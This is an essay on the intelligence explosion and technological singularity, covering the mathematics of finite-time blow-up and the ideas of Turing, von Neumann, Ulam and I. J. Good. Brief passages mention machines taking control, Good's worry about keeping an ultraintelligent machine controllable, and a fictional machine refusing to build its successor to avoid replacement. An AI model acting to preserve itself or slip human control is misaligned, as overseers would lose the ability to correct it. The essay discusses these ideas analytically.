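# Machines that design better machines: the intelligence explosion and the singularity as a mathematical infinity

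## How a growth curve can reach infinity at a finite date

An intelligence explosion is a supposed runaway process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good named it in 1965. A closely related idea is the technological singularity, a supposed point in history at which technical progress becomes so fast, or its makers so intelligent, that earlier ways of forecasting fail. Most people argue about these ideas in words, but a few have written the argument as an equation for growth, and some of those equations have solutions that become infinite on a specific date. This can also happen with equations for growth outside AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to the world's population, and its solution became infinite in November 2026.

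Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. The point where it happens is a singularity, a general term for any point at which a function or equation stops being well defined. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that people now use "singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, even if growth stays finite.

### Three growth laws

Suppose that on 1 January 2000 a quantity x, such as the speed of a computer or the output of a laboratory, equals 1 and is growing at 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. Whether x reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how the growth rate changes as x gets bigger.

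If the growth rate stays at 10 percent a year, growth is exponential. The equation is dx/dt = ax, where dx/dt is the rate at which x is rising and a is 0.1 per year. x doubles every 6.9 years.

If the percentage growth rate shrinks towards zero as x nears some ceiling C, growth is logistic: dx/dt = ax(1 − x/C). The curve looks exponential at first, then levels off. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) gives the example of sheep on an island with limited grass. The sheep population of Tasmania roughly followed this pattern after people brought sheep there around 1800.

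If the percentage growth rate rises with x, growth is hyperbolic: dx/dt = ax^(1+k), with k above 0. When k is 1, the percentage rate is proportional to x. With a at 0.1, for example, the rate is 20 percent a year when x is 2 and 100 percent a year when x is 10.

| Years since the start | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
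| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 50 | 148 | 60 | no value |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.6 | no value |

The hyperbolic column ends on 1 January 2010. To see why, follow 1/x^k instead of x. By the chain rule its rate of change is −kx^(−k−1) times ax^(1+k), and the powers of x cancel to leave −ak. So 1/x^k falls in a straight line. It starts at 1/x₀^k, where x₀ is the starting value of x, and it hits zero after a time

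T = 1/(a k x₀^k).

When 1/x^k reaches zero, x is infinite. In the running example, 1/x starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, so it reaches zero after ten years. If x started at 2 instead, 1/x would start at 0.5 and reach zero after five years. This matches the table, where x passes 2 at year five, with five years left.

Johansen and Sornette (2001) stress in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive k is enough to make x infinite at a finite date. A small k can put that date very far off. With k at 0.01, the wait is a thousand years. When k is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no date. Growth is then exponential, and the solution, x₀e^(at), eventually passes every finite level but is finite at every finite t. In the example, x takes 138 years to reach a million, 207 to reach a billion, and another 69 for each further factor of a thousand.

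### The same thing without calculus

The hyperbolic curve in the table takes five years to double the first time, two and a half the second time, then one and a quarter, and so on. The total time in years is 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...). Each term in the brackets covers half of the gap between the running total and 2, so the sum approaches 2 without passing it, and infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

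Sornette and Cauwels work through a slower version. A population of two grows at 2 percent a year, and the growth rate doubles each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the next 17.33, the next 8.66, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 69.3 years. At year 69.16 there are still only 1,024 individuals, so nearly all of the growth happens in the last couple of months.

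Growth can reach infinity at a finite date even if each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. The doublings after the first are a copy of the whole series shrunk by q, so the total time S equals D + qS, which gives S = D/(1 − q). With a first doubling of five years, growth reaches infinity after 50 years if q = 0.9 and after 500 if q = 0.99. If q is 1, the doublings never get shorter and the total time has no limit. In the equation for hyperbolic growth with exponent k, q = 2^(−k).

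Doubling times that keep shrinking don't always take a curve to infinity at a finite date. Suppose the doublings take 5 years, then 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on. They get as short as you like, but the total time is 5 years multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, and that sum grows past any bound, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, as are the next four fractions together, the next eight, and so on. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord emphasizes a class of curves between exponential growth and blow-up, which outrun every exponential but stay finite at every date. The equation dx/dt = x log x gives one of them. Growth that stays finite can still be very fast. On the schedule above, x would double a million times in about 72 years.

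Ord's general test applies to a growth law of the form dx/dt = f(x), with f always positive. Growing by a small step dx takes time dx/f(x). The curve reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if these times, added up from the starting value to infinity, have a finite total.

### What has to feed back

In the AI versions of the argument, the rising growth rate comes from recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished getting better at making improvements from getting better at tasks. The system can be a single program rewriting its own code or a whole research operation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure among the parts of such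 an operation. Ord uses the term even more broadly, to include cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

A definition that broad leaves the shape of the curve open. Let x now stand for the system's ability at research.

- **Exponential:** doubling x exactly doubles the yearly gain in x.
- **Hyperbolic:** doubling x multiplies the yearly gain by some fixed factor greater than two, however large x already is. This could happen if better machines both found bigger improvements and found them sooner. Were each effect proportional to x, the gain would go as x squared, and k would be 1.
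- **Logistic:** the gain is proportional to x at first, and then the room for improvement runs out.

Feedback can also be too weak for any of these. If improvements get harder to find, so that the yearly gain rises only with the square root of x, the doublings in the running example take 8.3 years, then 11.7, then 16.6. Each system still helps to build a better one, but percentage growth slows. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if the feedback is strong enough and remains so as the systems improve. *From AGI to ASI* calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, which seems right.

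The time each trip around the loop takes also matters. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) observes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Ord turns this into a theorem. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, there is no blow-up, however much each trip adds, because only finitely many trips fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. In the running example, x is about a million after the twentieth doubling. The twenty-first would have to finish within two and a half minutes, which is very little time to design and build a machine.

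### Why an infinity usually counts against the model

Scientists who find an infinity in their equations usually suspect a flaw in the equations. Ray Solomonoff took this view of his own 1985 equations, which gave an infinite research community. The physicist Peter Bergmann agreed, and *Adversus singularitates* (Romero, 2012) quotes him as saying that a theory of gravity with unavoidable singularities "carries within itself the seeds of its own destruction". But *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities* (2021) reports that some philosophers have tried to define the sense in which general relativity "breaks down" and found nothing that justifies calling it incomplete.

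Aircraft wings are an easier case because engineers could take measurements. Air flowing past a thin wing obeys an equation that is hard to solve. In the 1920s Ludwig Prandtl in Germany and Hermann Glauert in Britain each simplified it by assuming that the wing disturbs the air only slightly, and by dropping every term in which two small disturbances are multiplied together. Under the resulting Prandtl–Glauert rule, the pressure coefficient (a standard measure of pressure on the wing) equals its low-speed value divided by √(1 − M²), where M, the Mach number, is flight speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At M = 0.5 the correction is 15 percent. The rule gives 2.3 times the low-speed value at M = 0.9, 7 times at 0.99, and infinity at 1.

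Spreiter (1952), in *On the Application of Transonic Similarity Rules*, explains why the simplified theory fails near Mach 1. The theory assumes a small disturbance, but the disturbance it calculates near Mach 1 is no longer small, which contradicts the assumption. One of the terms it drops is the product of the disturbance and its own gradient. At low speeds this term is negligible next to the main term, but the main term carries the factor 1 − M², which vanishes at the speed of sound, so the dropped term can no longer be ignored there. The infinity also depends on assuming a wing of infinite span. For some thin wings of finite span, the same theory gives finite values almost everywhere at Mach 1.

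Real wings behaved differently. Anderson, in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, recounts how Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales built a high-speed wind tunnel in 1918 and saw the lift of a wing section drop sharply at 350 miles per hour, where the rule predicts a rise. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs photographed the cause, a shock wave on the wing, behind which the airflow separated from the surface. On 14 October 1947 the Bell X-1 rocket plane flew smoothly past Mach 1 to Mach 1.06 without meeting an infinite force. Approaching the speed of sound was dangerous, though, because lift fell and drag soared. Ralph Virden, a Lockheed test pilot, died in 1941 when he could not pull out of a high-speed dive.

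So a formula can predict a false infinity close to where a real change occurs. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities in general as idealizations that never occur in nature but signal a coming change of regime. The wing formula, however, did not show what the change would be.

Some equations produce an infinity even when nobody has dropped any terms from them. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, can develop a singularity in finite time. The company announced the result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) specifies that the proof concerns a fluid under a smooth external force. No real fluid can follow the equations all the way to the singularity because, as Smithsonian Magazine explains, they treat a fluid as continuous, while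 real fluids consist of atoms and molecules.

Some infinities are harmless. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between failures. If failures stop altogether, that average becomes infinite, while the success rate only reaches 100 percent. Whether an infinity is absurd depends on what the quantity measures.

### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about the singularity often confuse whether the model reaches infinity, where it stops being valid, and how much growth has already happened by that point.

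The Prandtl–Glauert rule reaches infinity at Mach 1, but for Caldwell and Fales's wing section it had stopped being valid by 350 miles per hour, roughly 46 percent of the speed of sound. At that speed the rule gives an increase of only about 13 percent.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, but he argues that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still cover an enormous range of growth. In the running example, if no doubling can take less than a month, the hyperbolic law holds for six doublings, until x is 64, about eight weeks before the infinite date. After that x doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth but still multiplies x by 4,096 a year. If the shortest possible doubling takes a day, the law holds until x is about 2,000, and if it takes three minutes, until x is about a million. The equation gives the same date for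 the infinity, 1 January 2010, in all three cases.

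## Turing and von Neumann: machines past a critical size, 1948–1958

People imagined machines overtaking humans long before anyone could program a computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler warned that people were "creating our own successors". He noted that machinery already helped to make machinery, but people made all the improvements, and machines could not yet reproduce without them. In John W. Campbell's short story *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines build better versions of themselves without human help. When aliens invade, the machines evolve past them in a single night. A scientist in the story explains that a machine can change "far more swiftly than life", as quoted in Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*.

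Mahendra Prasad credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to a much earlier thinker, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (2019). Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns people who judge independently whether a statement is true, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. The more people there are, the more likely the majority is to be right. Prasad finds a feedback loop in which better collective judgment leads to better schooling and health, which produce more and wiser judges. But the loop contains no machines, and it raises a probability, which cannot exceed 1. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time, so adding more people can improve the result only slightly.

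### Turing's atomic pile

Alan Turing compared minds to nuclear chain reactions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the Turing test. He was answering an objection from Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only do what people knew how to order it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds briefly and then stops, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

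Turing also used an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, as a comparison. A neutron that enters the pile can split an atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape through the surface, and the chain reaction dies away. A larger pile has less surface for its volume. Past a critical size, each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and the reaction grows until it destroys the pile.

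Turing suggested that most human minds are below critical size, since an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are above it, and in these a single idea can set off a whole theory of "secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas". Animal minds seemed to him clearly subcritical. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

He did not claim to have shown that it can. He called the comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an introduction to the paper by Jack Copeland, thought Turing had written the whole paper as propaganda to make people take machine intelligence seriously.

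In this comparison, the machine produces more ideas but does not itself improve. Two other passages in the paper come closer to describing self-improvement. Turing expected that machines would soon help to write their own programs and predict the effects of changes to their own structure. He also proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, and trying another design if it learned badly. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a fix instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. The experimenter is a person, though, so a better child machine does not speed up the search for the next one.

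In about 1951 Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler developed the ideas of his letter.

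Turing forecast that machines would overtake people, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. A scholar who never died and learned at a steady pace would eventually know more than any mortal. Turing's two reasons fit steady growth as well as any other kind, and neither is about machines building better machines.

### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and pioneer of computer design, had already considered machines that build machines. He presented the idea in a lecture called *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, California, on 20 September 1948.

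Von Neumann started from a puzzle. A machine that builds another machine apparently has to contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to carry out that description. So the builder should be more complicated than anything it builds, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Factory tools fit this pattern, but living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

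To show that machines could escape the pattern too, von Neumann imagined one floating in a reservoir of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds. It consists of three units:

- **A, the constructor,** builds any machine out of the loose parts, given a coded description of it.
- **B, the copier,** duplicates any description, much as a machine might duplicate a punched tape.
- **C, the controller,** has A build the machine in the description, has B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine and sets it free.

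If this machine is given a description of A, B and C together, A builds a second set of all three, B copies the description, and C puts the copy inside the new set. The offspring is identical to the parent and can reproduce in the same way. Because A reads the description as instructions and B only copies it, the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

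If the description also covers another machine, F, the parent produces F as well as a copy of itself. A random change in the part of the description that covers F passes to all later generations, which then produce a slightly different F. A change in the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, identifies von Neumann's as the first design for a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose factory.

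Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build their equals or even their superiors. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he guessed that this minimum was in the millions of parts, though he admitted he had no good estimate. The largest computer he knew of, the ENIAC, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes.

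The text of the Illinois lectures contains the phrase "critical size", which I. J. Good would also use, and the statement that above this size the building of machines by machines "can become explosive" if someone arranges it properly. The wording may not be von Neumann's. The lectures came out only in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), nine years after his death. Its editor, Arthur Burks, worked from a poor typescript of a recording that no longer exists, and warned readers that he had edited much of the text heavily. The threshold itself is certainly von Neumann's, since it is in his Hixon lecture, published in 1951. But in that lecture complication becomes "self-supporting and even increasing", which is much milder than "explosive".

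Von Neumann made a strong case that a machine can build its equal, but a weaker one that it can build its superior. His constructor can build something larger than itself if it has a longer description to work from. In his scheme, either a person writes that description or a random mutation produces it, and none of the three units designs anything. In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann listed as a separate question whether machines building machines could progress from simple to complicated types and from less to more efficient ones. He thought the question needed a clearer formulation, above all of "efficiency", before an answer could mean much.

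*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, interprets von Neumann's threshold as the complexity that evolution by natural selection requires, since growing crystals already copy themselves without becoming more complex. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) turned part of the idea into a theorem. It assigns each machine a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring. A machine can avoid this loss if and only if its own rank reaches a certain threshold, which again is a condition for not getting worse rather than for improving.

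The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch took part in the discussion after the Hixon lecture. Four years later he retold von Neumann's argument in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (1952), a paper mainly about machines that learn the rules of chess by playing. He added that such a machine, because it could learn, could make other machines "better adapted to its environment". The improvement comes from what the parent has learned, so nobody has to supply a better description or wait for a mutation.

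That is nearly an intelligence explosion, but McCulloch applied the idea to the past, proposing that humans are themselves the product of robots begotten by simpler robots, "back to the primordial slime". He also did not say that the better-adapted machines would be better at making machines. If a robot built one that played stronger chess but was no better at building robots, the improvement would stop after one generation.

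### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Suppose that each event in a chain, such as an atom splitting or an idea prompting another idea, causes m further events on average. For von Neumann's machines, m can stand for a machine's complexity divided by its parent's. If the chain starts from 1, generation n has size m^n.

When m is below 1, the chain dies away, and its total size over all generations is 1/(1 − m). One idea put into a mind with m = 0.9 leads to ten ideas in all, counting the first, and with m = 0.99 it leads to a hundred. At m = 1 the formula gives infinity, but the total would take forever to get there, because each generation adds only one idea on average.

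When m is above 1 and each generation takes the same time τ, the size after a time t is m^(t/τ). This growth is exponential, so it can be extremely fast, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10^24 atoms. If every atom that splits causes two more to split, and each generation takes ten billionths of a second, about eighty generations would split them all in less than a millionth of a second. In a real bomb, the metal blows apart before that happens.

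A chain past its critical size therefore reaches infinity at a finite date only if its generations also get shorter quickly enough. In the table, the first generation always takes one year.

| Multiplication factor m | Every generation takes a year | Each generation takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | dies away | dies away within two years |
| 1 | stays the same | stays the same |
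| 1.1 | doubles every 7.3 years | infinite after two years |
| 2 | doubles every year | infinite after two years |

In the right-hand column, the date of the infinity is the same for m = 1.1 and m = 2, because the date depends only on how long the generations take. The multiplication factor affects the date only if larger or more complex machines build faster. For example, if the time per generation were inversely proportional to complexity, the infinity would come after two years with m = 2 and after eleven years with m = 1.1.

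In von Neumann's reservoir, more complex machines might well build more slowly, because they have longer descriptions to read and more parts to catch. He did not say that they would build faster. Suppose that complexity doubles in each generation but that the building time doubles too, from one year to two, then four, then eight. After n generations, complexity has reached 2^n and 2^n − 1 years have passed. Complexity therefore grows linearly rather than exponentially, even though m is 2 throughout. Larger machines would have to handle parts faster, perhaps with more arms, just to keep the growth exponential.

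The parts would also run out. Von Neumann assumed a practically unlimited supply, which is reasonable for proving that self-reproduction is possible but not for forecasting growth. If the number of machines starts at one and doubles each generation, a supply of parts for a billion machines runs out in about thirty generations.

### Ulam's sentence

The best-known early use of the word "singularity" for human history is in a long obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, a friend of Ulam's, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled one conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

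Ulam's sentence about the singularity is a summary, though later writers often treat it as von Neumann's own words. Prasad, for instance, writes that von Neumann was "quoted as claiming" that technological progress was approaching "a mathematical singularity", where the word "mathematical" is Prasad's addition. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's remark in the preceding sentence, about the possibility that humanity might lose its interest in science, but not around the sentence about the singularity. The summary doesn't show which of the two men used the phrase, when they talked, or whether von Neumann believed that progress really was approaching a singularity.

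Ulam describes the conversation as being about technology and human life in general, and does not mention thinking machines. He discusses von Neumann's theory of automata a few pages later, but does not connect it to the conversation. Vernor Vinge, who later popularized "singularity" as a word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, also thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Von Neumann's threshold for machines and the remark about a singularity are therefore separate ideas, and combining them into an early theory of the intelligence explosion would be a mistake.

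"Gives the appearance" is also sensibly cautious, because accelerating progress can look like the approach to a singularity when there is none ahead. On an ordinary graph, any exponential curve seems about to become vertical near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is.

### A pole and an essential singularity

In mathematics, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning, and hyperbolic growth has a different kind of singularity. The term comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. These numbers have the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and each is a point on a plane rather than on the ordinary number line.

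The hyperbolic curve that grows from 1 to infinity in ten years has the formula x = 10/(10 − t), with t in years. Its singularity at t = 10 is a pole, the simplest kind of infinity. The size of x goes to infinity from whichever direction t approaches 10 in the complex plane. A pole is also easy to remove. Here, multiplying x by (10 − t) leaves the constant 10.

The function e^(1/z) behaves much more wildly near z = 0. As z approaches zero from the right, the function grows without bound, reaching about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and a 44-digit number at z = 0.01. As z approaches from the left, the function shrinks towards zero and is already down to 0.000045 at z = −0.1. As z approaches along the imaginary axis, the function keeps a constant size of 1 and circles the origin faster and faster. So it has no limit at zero, not even an infinite one.

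Within any distance of zero, however small, e^(1/z) comes as close as you like to every complex number. For example, it equals 5 whenever 1/z = 1.609 + 2πin, where 1.609 is the natural logarithm of 5 and n is any whole number, because adding a whole-number multiple of 2πi to an exponent leaves the exponential unchanged. A large n makes 1/z large and therefore puts z very close to zero. The same method works for every number except zero, which the function never reaches but approaches as z goes to zero from the left.

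Multiplying by a power of z can remove a pole at zero, but not the singularity of e^(1/z). The series for e^(1/z) is 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …, with no last term, so infinitely many terms still blow up at zero after multiplying by any power of z.

If Ulam or von Neumann meant the term in this sense, the phrase would suggest something stranger than infinite growth. Near the singularity, history could come close to any state, and what happened would depend on how it got there. That fits the idea that human affairs as we know them would end, but the technical sense fits other parts of the sentence badly. The function e^(1/z) is well behaved on both sides of zero, so it can continue beyond the singularity. History also moves along a line, and on a line a function can stay bounded near an essential singularity. For example, sin(1/z) has one at zero too, but as z approaches zero along the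 ordinary number line, the function only swings between −1 and 1, faster and faster.

Both men knew the definition, but "essential" is also an everyday word for "fundamental", and Ulam does not say what function he would have in mind. On the next page he borrows another term from complex analysis, writing that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, this means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, in the only way that keeps it smooth in the complex sense. Ulam obviously used that term as a figure of speech, so he may well have meant "essential singularity" as one too, although a mathematician can choose a metaphor for its exact meaning. Ulam reported that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but that von Neumann then thought another calamity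 extremely likely almost immediately afterwards, and it did not come.

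## I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion, 1951–1965

I. J. Good was the main statistician under Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he also produced more than half of the theory for using Colossus, an early electronic computer that the codebreakers used against German ciphers. Turing and Good played chess at Bletchley and talked about intelligent machines, as James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*.

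Good connected Turing's idea of machines that outstrip people with von Neumann's idea of machines that build machines. He observed that designing machines takes intelligence, so a more intelligent machine should be better at it. He took about twelve years to reach this argument. The paper in which he set it out, which introduced the term "intelligence explosion", cites three of his earlier pieces, from 1951, 1959 and 1962, and the idea is noticeably different in each.

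### A machine that does its own programming

The earliest piece is Good's short review, in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), of a textbook on computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree had kept an open mind about whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good replied that if any future machine could do so, the machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though inconveniently, because they only needed a suitable program. He added that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being a superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

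Good remarked that such speculation would not suit Hartree's matter-of-fact style, and went back to reviewing the book. A machine that writes its own programs is working on what makes it clever. An intelligence explosion also requires the improved machine to write better programs than before, which Good did not say in 1951.

### The hundred-million-dollar machine

On 17 December 1958 Good gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in New York State, and IBM printed it the following June. Most of the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is about the perceptron, an artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to tell shapes apart. The idea of an intelligence explosion already appears on the last page, and Good's curriculum vitae (2004) lists his perceptron work under 1958–59. Barrat gives later dates for both, placing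 Good's study of the perceptron in 1960 and the origin of the intelligence explosion idea two years after that.

Good said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, "at a cost of $100,000,000", people could put it to work designing an even better one. At that point an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

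The hundred million dollars was a guess at the price of the first machine, a thousand times the grant Rosenblatt had just received. Good did not estimate how much better the second machine would be or how soon it would arrive. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain might appear in 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is between about 1972 and 1988. The guess was conditional on success within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

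Good also drew a new conclusion from "critical size", a phrase Turing had applied to an atomic pile. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near the critical size. If so, the world would have no very good machines until shortly before the explosion, and a great many exceedingly good ones soon after it.

This worried Good, who saw a remedy in the programs other researchers were writing for ordinary general-purpose computers. These programs played chess or proved theorems in geometry, with limited success. He considered this work especially important because it would lengthen the transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt". His reasoning seems to be that partial successes on ordinary computers would show people what was coming while the machines were still weak.

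The very short transition depends on the claim about usefulness, which later events have not supported. Barrat lists speech recognition, handwriting recognition and credit approval among the jobs that neural networks were doing by 2013, when no network was close to designing its own successor. Useful machines arrived decades before critical ones, so people got much of the warning Good wanted. But a long approach can still end in a rapid explosion, so the early arrival of useful machines is little evidence of how fast progress would be once a machine passed the critical size.

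Another passage of the lecture comes close to the modern idea of recursive self-improvement, though Good did not connect it with the explosion. Good said that an organization learns if experience leads it to improve its procedure for reaching its aim. The method it uses to modify that procedure is itself a procedure, "of type II", which the organization can also learn to improve, and so on upwards. This is very nearly Yudkowsky's distinction between getting better at tasks and getting better at making improvements. Good used his idea to speculate about the layers of the human cortex.

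### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route to the first machine. He suggested that the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one.

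He wrote that an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. An endnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", the only definition of the word in any of these texts. This describes a high but finite speed, and steady exponential growth could meet the definition if its rate were high enough.

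Good also considered that the process might stall because a brain with more than a certain number of neurons could not be organized well, as happens with oversized businesses and countries. That would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make a human top-heavy, which would not limit a machine. He regarded it as "odds on" that machine intelligence has no upper limit. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

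An editor's note in the chapter suggests that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. This is a separate obstacle from a ceiling on machines, which was all that Good's bet covered. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### The paper of 1965

Good drafted his best-known paper in April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964 and published it in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Nearly all of it is about neural networks, memory and the nature of meaning, and only one paragraph and a few remarks discuss the intelligence explosion.

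Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

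Later writers often leave out Good's proviso that the first machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The proviso is strange because people could hardly trust the advice of a machine that was not already docile, so they would need some other way to make it docile in the first place. It also covers only the first machine, though by Good's own argument better ones would soon replace it, and each of them would have to be docile too.

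Good discussed an objection from a science fiction story he did not name, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This reply is reasonable, though limited, since a machine that fears replacement has no obvious reason to refuse an upgrade.

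B. V. Bowden, a pioneer of British computing, raised an economic objection on television in August 1962, saying there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, and that the usual method could then no longer compete. He took Bowden's remark as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

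Good gave no grounds for the figure of double the cost. The closest he came was the lizard-to-Newton ladder of 1962, where the last step up is easy, presumably because Newton's brain was built much like everyone else's. But the ladder stops at Newton, and an ultraintelligent machine has to be far beyond him. The reply to Bowden also covers only the cost of the first ultraintelligent machine, so even if Good was right, the second might cost ten times as much.

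Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine to judge whether it was worth the expense. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good used this figure as a unit and suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £100 quadrillion. He calculated that simulating all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", £100 million, without seeing the machine first.

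Good qualified the joke by writing that the value was very large "although the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. An enormous value of unknown sign is not a reason to build the machine. If disaster is more likely than success and equally large, the expected value is negative, which is a reason not to build it.

Good predicted that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but he was much closer on the method. He expected the first such machine to use a very large artificial neural network working in parallel, with the artificial neurons communicating by miniature radio. He also expected it to handle ordinary language very well and to learn partly by reinforcement. Apart from the radio, these features are familiar from present-day AI.

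### The argument step by step

Good's paragraph moves quickly from one ultraintelligent machine to an explosion. Its steps are easier to check if they are numbered:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. People will design an ultraintelligent machine.
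5. So that machine can design one better than itself.
6. The better machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence will be left far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because Good built the conclusion into his definition. The fourth is a forecast. The fifth relies on his unstated reasoning that the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people could design, so a better designer should be able to produce something better.

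That argument has a gap, because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while a community of engineers with decades of accumulated knowledge would have designed it. A machine that outperforms each of them separately might not outperform all of them working together. Good could have answered that people would build many such machines. In 1962 he had pointed out that machines could communicate far faster than the members of a human committee can talk. Many machines working together would probably close the gap, but that they would be built is an extra assumption.

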